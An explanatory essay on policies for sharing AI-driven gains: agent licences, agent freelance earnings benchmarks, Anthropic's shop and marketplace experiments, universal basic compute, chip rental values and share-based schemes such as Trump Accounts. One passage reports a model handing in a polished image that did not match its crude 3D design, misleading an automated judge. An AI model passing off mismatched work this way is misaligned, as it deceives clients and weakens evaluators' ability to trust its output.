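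The money would come from the buyers, who would pay $15 for something that costs $3 to produce. Most of them are the same citizens who hold the licences. Someone who bought ten jobs a week, directly or through the prices of other goods, would pay an extra $120 and be no better off. People would gain if they bought less than average and lose if they bought more. Some jobs worth doing would also go undone, such as one that is worth $10 to a customer and costs only $3. A tax of $12 a job, with the revenue shared equally, would have much the same effect and wouldn't require anyone to count agents.

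Counting agents would be hard because one agent can run as a thousand copies. The limit would have to apply to the number of jobs or the amount of compute, and a tradable limit on compute begins to look like a compute endowment. Foreign agents could undercut the licensed ones unless the government blocked them. Large companies could bring their bookkeeping in-house and use agents without selling the work. If there were only one good developer, it could raise its licence fee by $12 and take the owners' profit.

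New York set a similar quota on taxis in 1937, requiring each to carry a medallion that its owner could sell. Around 2014, medallions sold for over $1 million. The scarcity meant higher fares and longer waits for passengers, and much of the benefit went to medallion owners who rented them out by the shift rather than to the people driving. When Uber and Lyft put thousands of cars on the road without medallions, the price dropped below $200,000 within a few years, and many drivers who had borrowed to buy one were ruined. A quota on agents would carry the same risk for anyone who bought a second licence on credit, and it would be easier to evade, because an unlicensed agent could work from outside the area where the quota applied.

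### What agents can earn from freelance work

The best evidence on whether agents can do paid work comes from the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025), which tests them on 240 real projects from freelancers on Upwork, including architectural drawings, animated advertisements, data analysis and web apps. The agent gets the client's brief and files. Human judges compare its work with what the professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median price was $200, but a few large projects raised the average price to $632.60. The projects don't include physical work or anything that requires talking to the client.

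When the index came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November its successor, Fable 5.2, reached 41.3%, about twice the score of the next best models in Anthropic's comparison (Hinchcliffe, 2026, *The Looming Labor Cliff*).

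These scores allow a rough estimate of what an owner would have made, assuming that clients pay the old human price for acceptable work and nothing for the rest, and that the agent is as likely to succeed on expensive projects as on cheap ones. With a success rate of 15.8%, the average attempt would have brought in about $100. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. Not every project would have used the full budget, but in July an owner who took on every project could easily have lost money.

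At a 41.3% success rate, the average attempt brings in about $261, which leaves a profit of $111 even if each attempt still costs $150. So by late 2026 an agent could plausibly earn a good income at human prices. But other people would then also have a reason to enter the trade, and nearly six in ten clients would still get work they couldn't use, which would soon lower the owner's ratings.

Careful owners could avoid some of these failures by accepting only the jobs that agents do well. Early successes were mostly in audio editing, logos and other images, report writing and finding data. But the other owners would do the same, so prices would probably fall fastest for those jobs.

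Owners could also check the work before sending it, though they can't yet leave this to another AI system. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. For a bathroom design project, GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture that didn't match it, which someone had to open the 3D file to notice. For now, an owner's ability to tell good work from bad is worth money, and it doesn't come with the agent.

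Other tests support this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Some people are earning more because of AI, but they are skilled workers who use it and still have to work the hours themselves.

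### A shop and a marketplace

Anthropic has also tried letting agents do business on their own. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, its model Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from the testing company Andon Labs restocked the shelves. The shop lost money in its first month or so. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and didn't take up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. The shop did considerably better later, with newer models and better tools. But it was a novelty with friendly customers on the premises, so it is a poor guide to what an agent would earn against ordinary competitors.

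Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a later experiment in which agents bargained with one another for a week to buy and sell the belongings of 69 employees. Each employee had a budget of $100 and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how to negotiate. The agents then made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without checking back, and the employees met to hand over the goods. One man's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Still, 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service.

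The employees didn't know that Anthropic was running four versions of the market at once. In two of them, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had a fifty-fifty chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges.

People represented by Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost a user roughly an eighth of the price, whether buying or selling. In one case, the same person sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Asking an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

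Whatever one side gains on the price, the other side loses, so the price advantage isn't new income. If everyone upgraded to the better model, the advantage would largely cancel out, though people might still benefit from the extra deals. A good bargaining agent is therefore most valuable to someone whose counterparts have a worse one. Giving every citizen the same basic agent would remove the advantage some citizens have over others, but citizens would also deal with landlords, insurers and employers, who could pay for better agents.

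Users of the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the survey could have missed a moderate preference, and Anthropic's employees are not typical consumers. But if the pattern holds elsewhere, people with poor agents will have little reason to complain or switch.

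### Unequal results from the same models

Agents also produce unequal results when everyone can buy the same ones. OpenAI compared business customers in the top tenth for AI usage with those in the middle tenth. The top tenth generated 2.6 times as many output tokens per active user in January 2026 and 8.3 times as many by June. They also made more use of plugins and skills, which connect a model to a company's own tools and methods. Among their weekly users, 21% had used plugins, compared with 9% at the typical firm, and 19% had used skills, compared with 3%.

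Tokens, which OpenAI sells, measure how much a firm uses AI, so a gap in tokens isn't necessarily a gap in profits. Some of the heavy use may be wasteful, and the top tenth may contain different firms each month. But the gap more than tripled in five months among companies with access to the same models, and OpenAI attributes it to differences in context, tools, training and how firms organise their work.

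Individual owners would probably differ in similar ways. A retired accountant who has old clients and can spot a wrong figure could make good use of an agent, while a warehouse worker given the same agent would struggle to find customers for it. The people most at risk from automation may be the least able to earn from an agent, particularly if automation has just reduced what their own skills can earn.

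## A personal allotment of computing power

A compute endowment is appealing because someone who can't find customers for an agent may still be able to sell the computing power the agent would have used. Compute is also more likely than agents to stay scarce enough to earn its owner money.

### Altman's versions of the idea

The best-known advocate is OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had earlier backed a basic income trial that paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month, according to TechSpot. In May 2024, on the technology podcast *All-In*, he wondered whether the future would look more like "universal basic compute". Everyone would get a slice of the computing power behind GPT-7, a model OpenAI hadn't built yet, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. He didn't say how big the slice would be, but he suggested that people would then own part of the productivity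 instead of receiving dollars, according to the transcript in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*.

In July 2025, Altman described how this might work to the comedian Theo Von in This Past Weekend's *#599* (2025). In his example, AI systems generate 20 quintillion tokens a year (a quintillion is a million trillion). Twelve quintillion would go to the ordinary market, and the other eight quintillion would be split equally among eight billion people, who could sell their tokens or pool them for an art project. Altman said everyone would get a trillion tokens, but the correct figure is a billion. He was making up the numbers as he spoke, and he called the proposal a crazy idea that might be a bad one.

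In the same interview he described a simpler possibility, in which everyone gets GPT-7 free and grows richer by using it, without owning any of the machines. But he also thought most of the value might go to whoever owns the computer clusters, in which case society would need a way to share it. He didn't want people to receive only a monthly cheque, because he thinks they need a say in the future as well as an income.

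By 2026 Altman had become less specific. The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* reports that he told *The Atlantic*'s chief executive in an interview on 30 April that he believed in universal basic income less than he once had. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, quotes him as now wanting "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". Equities are company shares, and OpenAI has also proposed a public fund to hold some. A shareholder gets what is left after the company has paid its costs, which may be nothing, while someone with a right to compute can use the machines even if the company loses money.

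### Tokens, machines or free access

"Universal basic compute" could mean a fixed number of tokens, a fixed share of the machines, or free access to a model. Suppose each is worth $1,000 in its first year. The token allotment would then be a billion tokens, priced at a dollar per million, and the share of the machines would be just large enough to produce that many.

The next year, better chips and software let the same share of the machines produce ten times as many tokens, and the price drops to ten cents per million. The billion tokens can still do the same work, but they now sell for only $100. The share of the machines yields ten billion tokens and is still worth $1,000. With free access, people get whatever the provider offers, which could be a much better model or the old one with more advertising.

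| | Token prices fall | Chips age | Demand outruns supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of tokens | Same work, less cash if sold | The supplier has to replace them | Worth more |
| Share of particular chips | More tokens if the software improves | Rent usually falls | Worth more |
| Share of the whole stock | More tokens | No loss if somebody pays for new chips | Worth more |
| Free access to a model | The provider can afford to offer more | The supplier has to replace them | The provider may tighten the limits |

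A tenfold fall in price in a year is plausible for a given quality of work. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. But people move on to better models, whose prices fall much less. Anthropic's latest price cut, for example, was 20%. A law that promised everyone a billion tokens would therefore have to specify the model, or the supplier could meet its obligation with its cheapest one.

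A share of particular chips needs no definition of a token, but the chips get old. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks the median advertised rent for three generations of chips from October 2024 to November 2026. Rent for the oldest chips, from before 2020, fell from $1.77 an hour to $1.06. Rent for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and rent for the newest rose from $2.12 to $5.45. So ageing chips can hold their value for a while during a shortage, but their holders would miss most of the gain from new ones.

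A share of the whole stock avoids this, and should also yield more tokens each year. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because newer hardware is better suited to running them. But someone has to keep buying that hardware, and a citizen with a fixed percentage of the stock hasn't paid for any of it.

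Free access is the easiest of the three to start, since AI companies already offer it. In the 2024 podcast, Altman regretted that GPT-4-level models were too expensive to give to free users. Days later, OpenAI released GPT-4o, which free users could try within limits. Companies pass on falling costs this way, but they choose when and how much.

### Selling an allotment

If people can sell their allotment, it is worth its market price in cash, minus any broker's fee. Someone with no interest in AI could sell a $1,000 allotment for nearly $1,000, while someone who would have spent $1,000 on AI anyway saves that much.

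If people can't sell their allotments, the heavy user still saves $1,000. But a person who would have paid only $60 for everything they do with AI gets $60 of benefit from an allotment that costs $1,000 to provide. A ban on sales would therefore hurt the people who use AI least, including many who have lost jobs to it. If the government pays for every allotment whether or not people use it, the ban could also benefit the supplier, just as shops profit from unspent gift cards.

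A tradable allotment is close to a cash payment that rises and falls with the price of compute, which can change quickly. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology, reports that the price of renting Nvidia's B200 chip went from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. An allotment of B200 time that sold for $100 before the rise would have sold for $214 after it. The allotment would protect people who need the computing, because they would have the same machine time whatever the price. It is less useful to someone who needs the money for rent every month and could not cope with a fall of the same size.

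Millions of people with small allotments would also need somewhere to sell them. Prices currently vary even for the same chip, and *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) puts an hour on Nvidia's H100 at anywhere from about $2 to $12, depending partly on the provider and on whether it can interrupt the customer's use. CSIS's *From the Petrodollar to the Tokendollar* suggests futures contracts in tokens, so that firms could fix their AI costs in advance. A standard contract of this kind would also make personal allotments easier to sell, though buyers and sellers would first have to agree on what counts as a token.

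### A trillion tokens each

At $1 per million tokens, a trillion tokens would be worth $1 million. If each of the world's eight billion people got that many every year, the total would be worth $8 quadrillion, more than 60 times the world's yearly output of roughly $120 trillion. The world could not buy that many tokens at that price, so either the price or the allotment would have to fall.

If buyers spent a tenth of world output on the tokens, the price would be about 0.15 cents per million tokens, and each person's trillion would be worth $1,500 a year. Giving everyone ten times as many tokens wouldn't make the allotments worth more unless buyers spent more on AI in total.

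Altman's example looks more reasonable when the division is done correctly. A billion tokens a year at a dollar per million would cost $1,000, and eight billion such allotments would cost $8 trillion, about 7% of world output. That total is still much more than anyone spends on AI today.

The quantities are also far beyond current production. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites an estimate that the world processed between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day in 2025, so eight quintillion a year would be at least 200 times as many. It assumes that each token takes 0.0005 watt-hours of electricity. At that rate, the whole American electricity supply would produce about 8.4 quintillion tokens a year, barely more than Altman would give away, though this isn't a permanent limit because efficiency is improving quickly. A trillion tokens each would take about a thousand times as much electricity. That would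 let everyone on Earth use AI nearly as heavily as OpenAI's top user, who uses about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026).

### What the world's AI chips would rent for

Rental prices give a better idea of what an equal share of today's computing would be worth. Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. Josh You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, puts the world's stock at around 20 million H100-equivalents, counting sales up to the end of 2025.

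The stock has grown a lot since then. Chip makers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to the company totals in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, companies added nearly 30 million more by early December 2026, for a total of about 50 million. Some of those chips will not yet be installed in a data centre.

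*H100 GPU Rental Rates Surge 40% to $2.35/Hour* puts the rental price of an H100 at $2.35 an hour in spring 2026, up nearly 40% since the previous October. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to demand for Anthropic's models, the growing use of open models, and newly funded AI companies looking for chips. Narahari cites a market median of $3.39 for the autumn, and Sarı's $1.60 for chips of the H100's generation can serve as a low figure. An H100 rented at $2.35 for all 8,760 hours of a year would earn about $20,600. The table divides the total by 343 million Americans and by the world's 8.3 billion people.

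| H100-equivalents | Rent per hour | Yearly rental value | Per American | Per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | $2.35 | $412 billion | $1,200 | $50 |
| 50 million | $1.60 | $701 billion | $2,040 | $84 |
| 50 million | $2.35 | $1.03 trillion | $3,000 | $124 |
| 50 million | $3.39 | $1.48 trillion | $4,330 | $179 |

These are rough numbers. Epoch AI's ranges for chip sales typically span a factor of two, and rents would fall if every chip that Google and Meta now use for search and advertising came onto the market at once. In the table, Americans also get the whole world's chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Counting only the chips in the United States lowers the $3,000 to about $2,200. People in most other countries would get very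 little unless Americans shared.

Chip owners also have to cover their costs out of the rent. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI cost $35 billion and has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, which works out to $50,000 per H100. If that investment lasts five years, it costs $10,000 a year, and electricity at eight cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $1,100. This leaves around $9,500 of the $20,600 annual rent, or about $1,400 per American and $57 per person worldwide, before accounting for staff, interest and idle time. If a government handed out the full $3,000 without paying the owners, nobody would build the next data centre. The government would have to raise most of the money through taxes or own the chips itself.

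The allotments would also use the entire stock, leaving nothing for anyone else. Altman's split would give people eight-twentieths of the stock, worth $1,200 in gross rent per American, or about $50 per person if it were shared worldwide.

His original version, a slice of one company's compute, would be worth much less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. At $2.35 an hour per H100-equivalent, all of that compute would be worth around $105 a year per American, or $4 per person worldwide. Only about half of it was running models for customers.

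These sums could grow quickly. The stock of computing power tripled in 2025, and Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply, which would keep rents up. Li and Bye estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026) that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models. That might be enough for one agent per American, but far too few for one per person worldwide. Cheaper models could allow billions of agents, though each would be less useful. If supply catches up with demand, rents could drop well below the figures in the table, even as everyone's share does more work.

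### Access that governments already offer

Governments have mostly subsidised AI use for particular groups, who can't sell their access. Estonia's AI Leap programme, which started in 2025, set out to give about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils and 3,000 teachers free AI tools, beginning with an education version of ChatGPT. India subsidises chip rental for start-ups, researchers and students, and in 2025 offered them chips for less than a dollar an hour.

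Britain considered something closer to universal access in 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, discussed with Altman a deal to give the whole country ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, at a reported cost of up to £2 billion. That is about £29 a person for a subscription that cost around £240 a year, which suggests that a bulk buyer might get a large discount, partly because many people would hardly use their accounts. The idea went no further at the time.

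The European Union provides the computing itself. Its EuroHPC programme pools publicly owned supercomputers, and since 2024 it has been setting up "AI Factories" that let European users train models on them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites these and an American initiative as proof that governments can provide compute on a large scale, but adds that the users don't govern it. The main users are researchers and companies, and someone who has lost an office job is unlikely to want to train a model.

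*To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (Frazier, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for individuals, a "Token Floor" that the US Congress would create. The Treasury would buy tokens in bulk, and every American would get a monthly allocation to spend with any certified provider. The money would come from a charge on the revenue of large AI developers, or from an existing fund that subsidises broadband. Frazier imagines the owner of a taqueria in Texas whose landlord and insurer both use AI against her, while she has a free chatbot that stops after five exchanges. The tokens would help her answer an eviction notice or challenge a refused claim. This is a good argument for access even if the tokens have little resale value, but they wouldn't replace her income if the restaurant closed.

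### Depending on one supplier

Critics often object that people would come to rely on whichever company supplies the compute. A commenter on Slashdot's transcript compared Altman to the farm lobby, which likes welfare programmes that spend money on its products. Weeks worries that compute credits from private companies would replace democratic citizenship with dependence on corporations, and prefers progressive taxes. Frazier likes allotments but thinks Altman's version would give a single company too much control.

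Meta's plan has met the same criticism. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, said that centralisation worried him more than any other AI risk, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). He promised everyone free or affordable access to Meta's AI, with an auction to set the price of extra computing. Daly replies in *The Future is for Everyone* that billions of people would then be running agents on one company's machines, under that company's rules. The auction makes this worse for people without much money, since the scarce computing goes to the highest bidders. Giving everyone an equal starting allotment to bid with or sell would be fairer, but Meta would still own the machines.

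Frazier's answer is to let people spend their tokens with any certified provider and switch as easily as they change banks. This works as long as several companies offer good models, but it does less about who owns the hardware those models run on. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so a person who switches from one to the other may only be moving from Microsoft's chips to Amazon's. Having five large owners is still much safer than having one, if they compete.

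Public compute would give citizens an alternative that no company controls. A government could run open-weight models in its own data centres and let citizens spend their allotments there, which would also limit what private suppliers could charge. But it would be expensive. A million H100-equivalents at $50,000 each would cost $50 billion and make up only about 2% of the world's stock. Users would also depend on the government to keep the machines up to date and not interfere with their accounts.

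Resale helps only if the buyer can use the computing power for something else. The buyer of a slice of GPT-7 still gets only GPT-7, so the slice's price would fall if a competitor released a better model or OpenAI tightened the rules. An hour on a chip is safer to hold because the buyer can run any model on it. People who sold their chip-hours every month wouldn't depend on any one developer, but a cash payment would give them the same freedom with much less trouble.

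## Universal basic capital: shares in every citizen's name

Shares avoid some of the problems of owning compute. Someone who owns a small piece of every large company doesn't depend on any one supplier, and doesn't have to find a buyer every month for machine time that becomes worthless if it isn't used.

In *Universal Basic Capital*, Nicolas Berggruen and Nathan Gardels make the best-known case for giving everyone such a stake. Berggruen is an investor who founded the Berggruen Institute, a Californian think tank, and Gardels edits its magazine, *Noema*. In the version they usually propose, a large fund invests for the whole population and each citizen has a personal account in it.

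Berggruen and Gardels start from the economist Thomas Piketty's condition r > g, which means that the return on capital (r) exceeds the growth rate of the economy (g). If capital returns 5% a year and wages grow by 2% a year, then over 30 years a reinvested fortune grows 4.3-fold and wages grow 1.8-fold. Berggruen and Gardels object that a basic income leaves this gap in place, because recipients still own nothing. They prefer to give people capital at the start, which they call "pre-distribution".

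The word makes the policy sound cheaper than it is, since somebody has to provide the shares. A government that taxes the rich to buy shares for the poor is redistributing wealth, much as it redistributes income when it taxes the rich and pays out cash. But the shares may grow in value, whereas people who receive cash will probably spend it, especially if they have urgent expenses such as rent.

### Grants for young adults

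Earlier proposals would have given people capital as money. In 1999 the American law professors Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott proposed a "stakeholder grant" of $80,000, over $150,000 in today's money, for nearly every US citizen in early adulthood. A 2% annual tax on wealth would have paid for it at first, and recipients who could afford it would have repaid the grant with interest when they died. Those who had finished high school could have spent the money on anything.

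The British economist Julian Le Grand proposed a smaller capital grant, about £10,000 at the age of 18, paid for by taxing inheritances. Trustees would have had to approve how each person spent it, such as on education or starting a business. Le Grand worried that some 18-year-olds would waste the money, a risk that Ackerman and Alstott accepted in order to treat people as adults.

Universal basic capital plans usually deal with this risk by keeping the money invested for many years, which also stops sensible people from using it in an emergency.

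### Who pays, who can sell and who votes

The table compares the stakeholder grant with four newer schemes.

| | What people get | Who pays | When they can take money out | Who votes the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder grant | Cash | Wealthy taxpayers | At once | Nobody, unless they buy shares |
| 2% share levy | A security that tracks the stock market | Shareholders of large companies | After 20 years | Probably a public fund |
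| Trump Accounts | A US share index fund | Taxpayers, families, employers, donors | From the year they turn 18 | The fund's managers |
| Innovation Accounts | A technology share index fund | Donors or taxpayers | Possibly every couple of years | Probably the fund's managers |
| Connecticut's baby bonds | A share of a state investment trust | State taxpayers | Between 18 and 30, for approved uses | The trust's managers |

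None of these schemes would give citizens much of the direct vote that Trammell and Ho associate with universal basic capital. An index fund's manager normally votes its shares, though some fund companies now let investors pick a general voting policy. Giving citizens shares in individual companies would fix this, but it would leave them more exposed to the failure of a single company.

Management fees matter more than they seem to. At a return of 7% a year, $1,000 grows to $3,380 in 18 years. A fee of 1% a year reduces that to $2,854, nearly a sixth less.

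Berggruen and Gardels report that advisers to the Trump Account programme have discussed lending each child the first $1,000 instead of giving it, to save public money. The child would repay the loan without interest after 18 years and, at a 7% return, keep $2,380. If the government borrows at 4%, the loan would cost it about half as much as a grant. The programme would need a rule for children whose accounts are worth less than $1,000 when the loan falls due.

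The rules on selling involve a similar compromise. If people can sell at once, many poor people will, as happened in some past share giveaways. A 20-year ban on selling would prevent that, but the shares would then be no help to someone who loses a job next year.

### A levy of 2% a year, paid in shares

Gardels describes a much bigger scheme that came out of a discussion with technology executives. Every listed company above a certain size would give a sovereign wealth fund shares worth 2% of its value each year. Adults who vote would receive a security that tracks the stock market. They would have to hold it for at least 20 years and would pay no tax on the gain.

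After one year the public owns 2% of each company. The next year the company issues new shares again, and everyone who already held shares, including the public, now has 98% of their earlier stake. The original shareholders therefore own 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%, after two years and 0.98ⁿ after n years. The public owns the rest:

public share = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

The table also follows an original shareholder with $100 of shares in a company that returns 7% a year, assuming the levy doesn't change that return.

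| Years | Public's share | Original owners' share | $100 holding, no levy | $100 holding, with levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 98% | $107 | $105 |
| 10 | 18% | 82% | $197 | $161 |
| 20 | 33% | 67% | $387 | $258 |
| 30 | 45% | 55% | $761 | $415 |

The public would own more than half of the shares in the 35th year. The levy lowers an owner's return from 7% to about 4.9% a year, so after 20 years the holding is worth a third less than it would be without the levy.

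A permanent levy of 2% of shares a year could cut share prices by about 40% soon after Congress passed it. Suppose a share trades at $100 and the company pays out $3 a year on it in dividends and buybacks, a yield of 3%. Investors who expected to lose 2% of their stake every year would want a yield of about 5% to make up for it, and a $3 payout gives that yield at a price of $60. The fall would be smaller if investors expected a later Congress to repeal the levy. The richest tenth would bear most of the loss because they own most of the shares, but pension savers would lose too.

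If the companies covered were worth $50 trillion before the levy and paid out 3% of that each year, the payouts would total $1.5 trillion a year. After 20 years, the public's third would be about $500 billion a year. Each of 270 million adults would get about $1,850 a year before any growth in profits, which would be a useful supplement but far less than a salary.

A levy in shares has practical advantages over a tax in cash. A company with no profits can still pay it, and the government doesn't need to value the company precisely, because the levy is 2% of the shares whatever they are worth. But if the levy applies only to listed companies, founders might keep their companies private, and if it has a size threshold, managers might split a company in two to stay below it.

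Gardels doubts that universal basic capital would drive firms out of the United States, since the country has invested so heavily in AI and the obvious alternatives are Europe and China. This argument is fairly convincing for a company like Nvidia, but less so for a start-up that hasn't yet decided where to incorporate.

The voting condition would also cause problems. Federal law makes it a crime to pay people to vote, so Congress would probably have to write an exception. Someone who is too ill to vote or who objects to every candidate might lose the money.

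Gardels also suggests smaller levies. A 1% levy on the big technology companies could pay for children's accounts after 2028. Later, a 0.5% levy could apply to every business worth more than about $5 billion until the public owned 5% of its shares, which would take a little over ten years. He argues that this isn't socialism, because the state only collects the shares and passes them on to private accounts. That defence fits the children's accounts better than the 2% scheme, in which a state fund would hold a third of each large company after 20 years.

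### Trump Accounts

The United States has already started giving shares to children on a small scale. Congress created Trump Accounts in its 2025 tax law, and they opened on 4 July 2026. The Treasury deposits $1,000 for each child born from 2025 through 2028 who is a US citizen with a Social Security number. Older children can have an account but don't get the deposit.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump Accounts* (2026), relatives and employers can together contribute up to $5,000 a year. The money must stay in a low-cost index fund of US shares until the year the child turns 18. Charities and governments can give more, but they must give the same amount to every child in a group, such as all the children in a state.

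Nobody can take money out for ordinary spending before the year the child turns 18. After that, the usual rules for American retirement accounts apply. Owners pay income tax on the government's deposit, charitable gifts and investment gains. If they withdraw money before 59½, they usually owe an extra 10% tax, with exceptions for higher education, up to $10,000 towards a first home, up to $1,000 a year for emergencies, and a few other uses. A 30-year-old who lost a job to an AI agent and withdrew much more than $1,000 to pay the rent would owe the extra tax on most of it.

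Tronco (2026) reports in *Nearly 70 million kids now have a Trump Account* that the Treasury had processed about 5.6 million forms from parents, covering less than a tenth of eligible children, before it began to open accounts automatically. By 1 October 2026 it had automatically opened more than 60 million, bringing the total to nearly 70 million. But a parent still has to claim the account before the child can get the $1,000. In the first week, parents claimed 164,000 of the automatic accounts, under 0.3%, according to Tiarsmith (2026) in *Trump Says Musk Is Giving SpaceX Stock To Millions Of Kids*.

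By early December about 1.7 million children had received the $1,000, roughly a quarter of those eligible, according to a *Wall Street Journal* calculation quoted in Political Wire's *Millions Aren’t Claiming Their Kids’ Trump Accounts* (2026). Primack (2026), in *Trump Accounts are catching on, but slowly*, blames the low take-up on lack of awareness, the president's unpopular name and an app that asks for photographs and sensitive information. In a September survey reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026), 55% of eligible parents knew about the accounts and 5% had opened one.

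### What $1,000 becomes after 18 years

If the money grows at a rate r each year, $1,000 becomes 1,000 × (1 + r)¹⁸ after 18 years. The table also gives the value adjusted for inflation of 2.5% a year, and the income an owner would get by withdrawing 4% of the account each year.

| Yearly return | Value at 18 | In today's money | Yearly income at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2,407 | $1,543 | $96 |
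| 7% | $3,380 | $2,167 | $135 |
| 10% | $5,560 | $3,565 | $222 |

So a child who gets only the government's deposit would reach 18 with enough for a used car in poor condition, or an income of about $11 a month at the middle rate. The official website advertises much larger sums, including $243,000 at age 55 from a single $1,000 deposit. Tronco points out that this would require returns of more than 10% a year. At 7%, the deposit would grow to about $41,000, which would buy what $10,600 buys today.

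Children whose families can save will end up with far more. If parents put in $5,000 at the end of every year, their child would have about $173,000 at age 18, assuming a 7% return and including the government's deposit. That is 51 times as much as a child whose parents added nothing would have. Berggruen and Gardels cite a survey in which half of Americans had less than $500 in savings, and they conclude that governments have to put in the first money. A flat $1,000 for everyone narrows the gap at birth, but the tax break on families' own savings can widen it later.

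### Gifts from Dell and Musk

Private donors have promised more than the government has so far deposited. In December 2025, Michael Dell, who founded the computer company, and Susan Dell pledged $6.25 billion to give $250 each to up to 25 million children aged ten and under. The children must live in ZIP codes where the median household income is below $150,000, which includes most of the country. At 7% a year, a ten-year-old's $250 would grow to about $430 by age 18. Dell said in late November 2026 that over 90% of the money was still unclaimed by parents.

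Elon Musk, who heads the rocket company SpaceX, promised on 19 October 2026 to give one of his shares to "every kid in America" the following year. He didn't define "kid" or mention Trump Accounts. On 25 November SpaceX said it would issue one new share for every active account, and Musk promised to match it with one of his own. Together the two shares were worth about $255 at that day's price, so the gift would cost nearly $18 billion if all 70 million accounts qualified.

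The pledge persuaded parents to claim accounts when official letters hadn't. They claimed nearly a million over the Thanksgiving weekend and, according to the investor Brad Gerstner, three million in the week to 6 December. Tronco (2026) reports in *Elon Musk urges parents to claim their kids' Trump Accounts* that Musk hoped to hand out SpaceX's shares within about a week of that date. He can't give his own shares until June 2027 because of a rule against early sales. SpaceX hadn't said whether children with unclaimed accounts would get anything.

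These gifts are also less diversified than an index fund. A SpaceX share was worth $165 in early July, when the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, pledged one to each of more than two million children. It was worth about $146 when Musk made his first promise and $127 when he doubled it less than six weeks later. The donors also decide whether to give again. Musk has said he will donate another share every year, but hasn't explained how.

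According to Goswami (2026), *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children*, one share per child was about 1% of Musk's holdings, so the company's half of the gift, 70 million new shares, would dilute existing shareholders by less than 1%. One year of the 2% levy would take more than twice as much.

### Accounts for adults

Accounts for newborns give nothing to someone who loses a job at 45. In *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, Sarah Cannon (2026), a technology investor and former White House adviser, proposes "Innovation Accounts" for adults, invested in an index of technology shares. She estimates that $1,000 for every American over 18 would cost about $270 billion, or $190 billion if households with more than $500,000 of wealth were left out. A $5 billion pilot, perhaps funded by people who have grown rich from AI, could give a million people $5,000 each.

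A technology index works a little like insurance, because it should do best if AI spreads quickly, which is also when its owners are most likely to lose their jobs. A fund of the whole market gives less of this protection, but it also loses less if the AI companies fail.

Cannon's example uses the Nasdaq-100 index, which returned 21% a year over the past decade and would have turned $5,000 into more than $33,000. Cannon warns that such returns may not continue. At 7% a year, the $5,000 would grow to about $9,800 in a decade. The index also lost around four-fifths of its value between 2000 and 2002 and took about 15 years to recover, a long wait for someone who needed the money to retrain.

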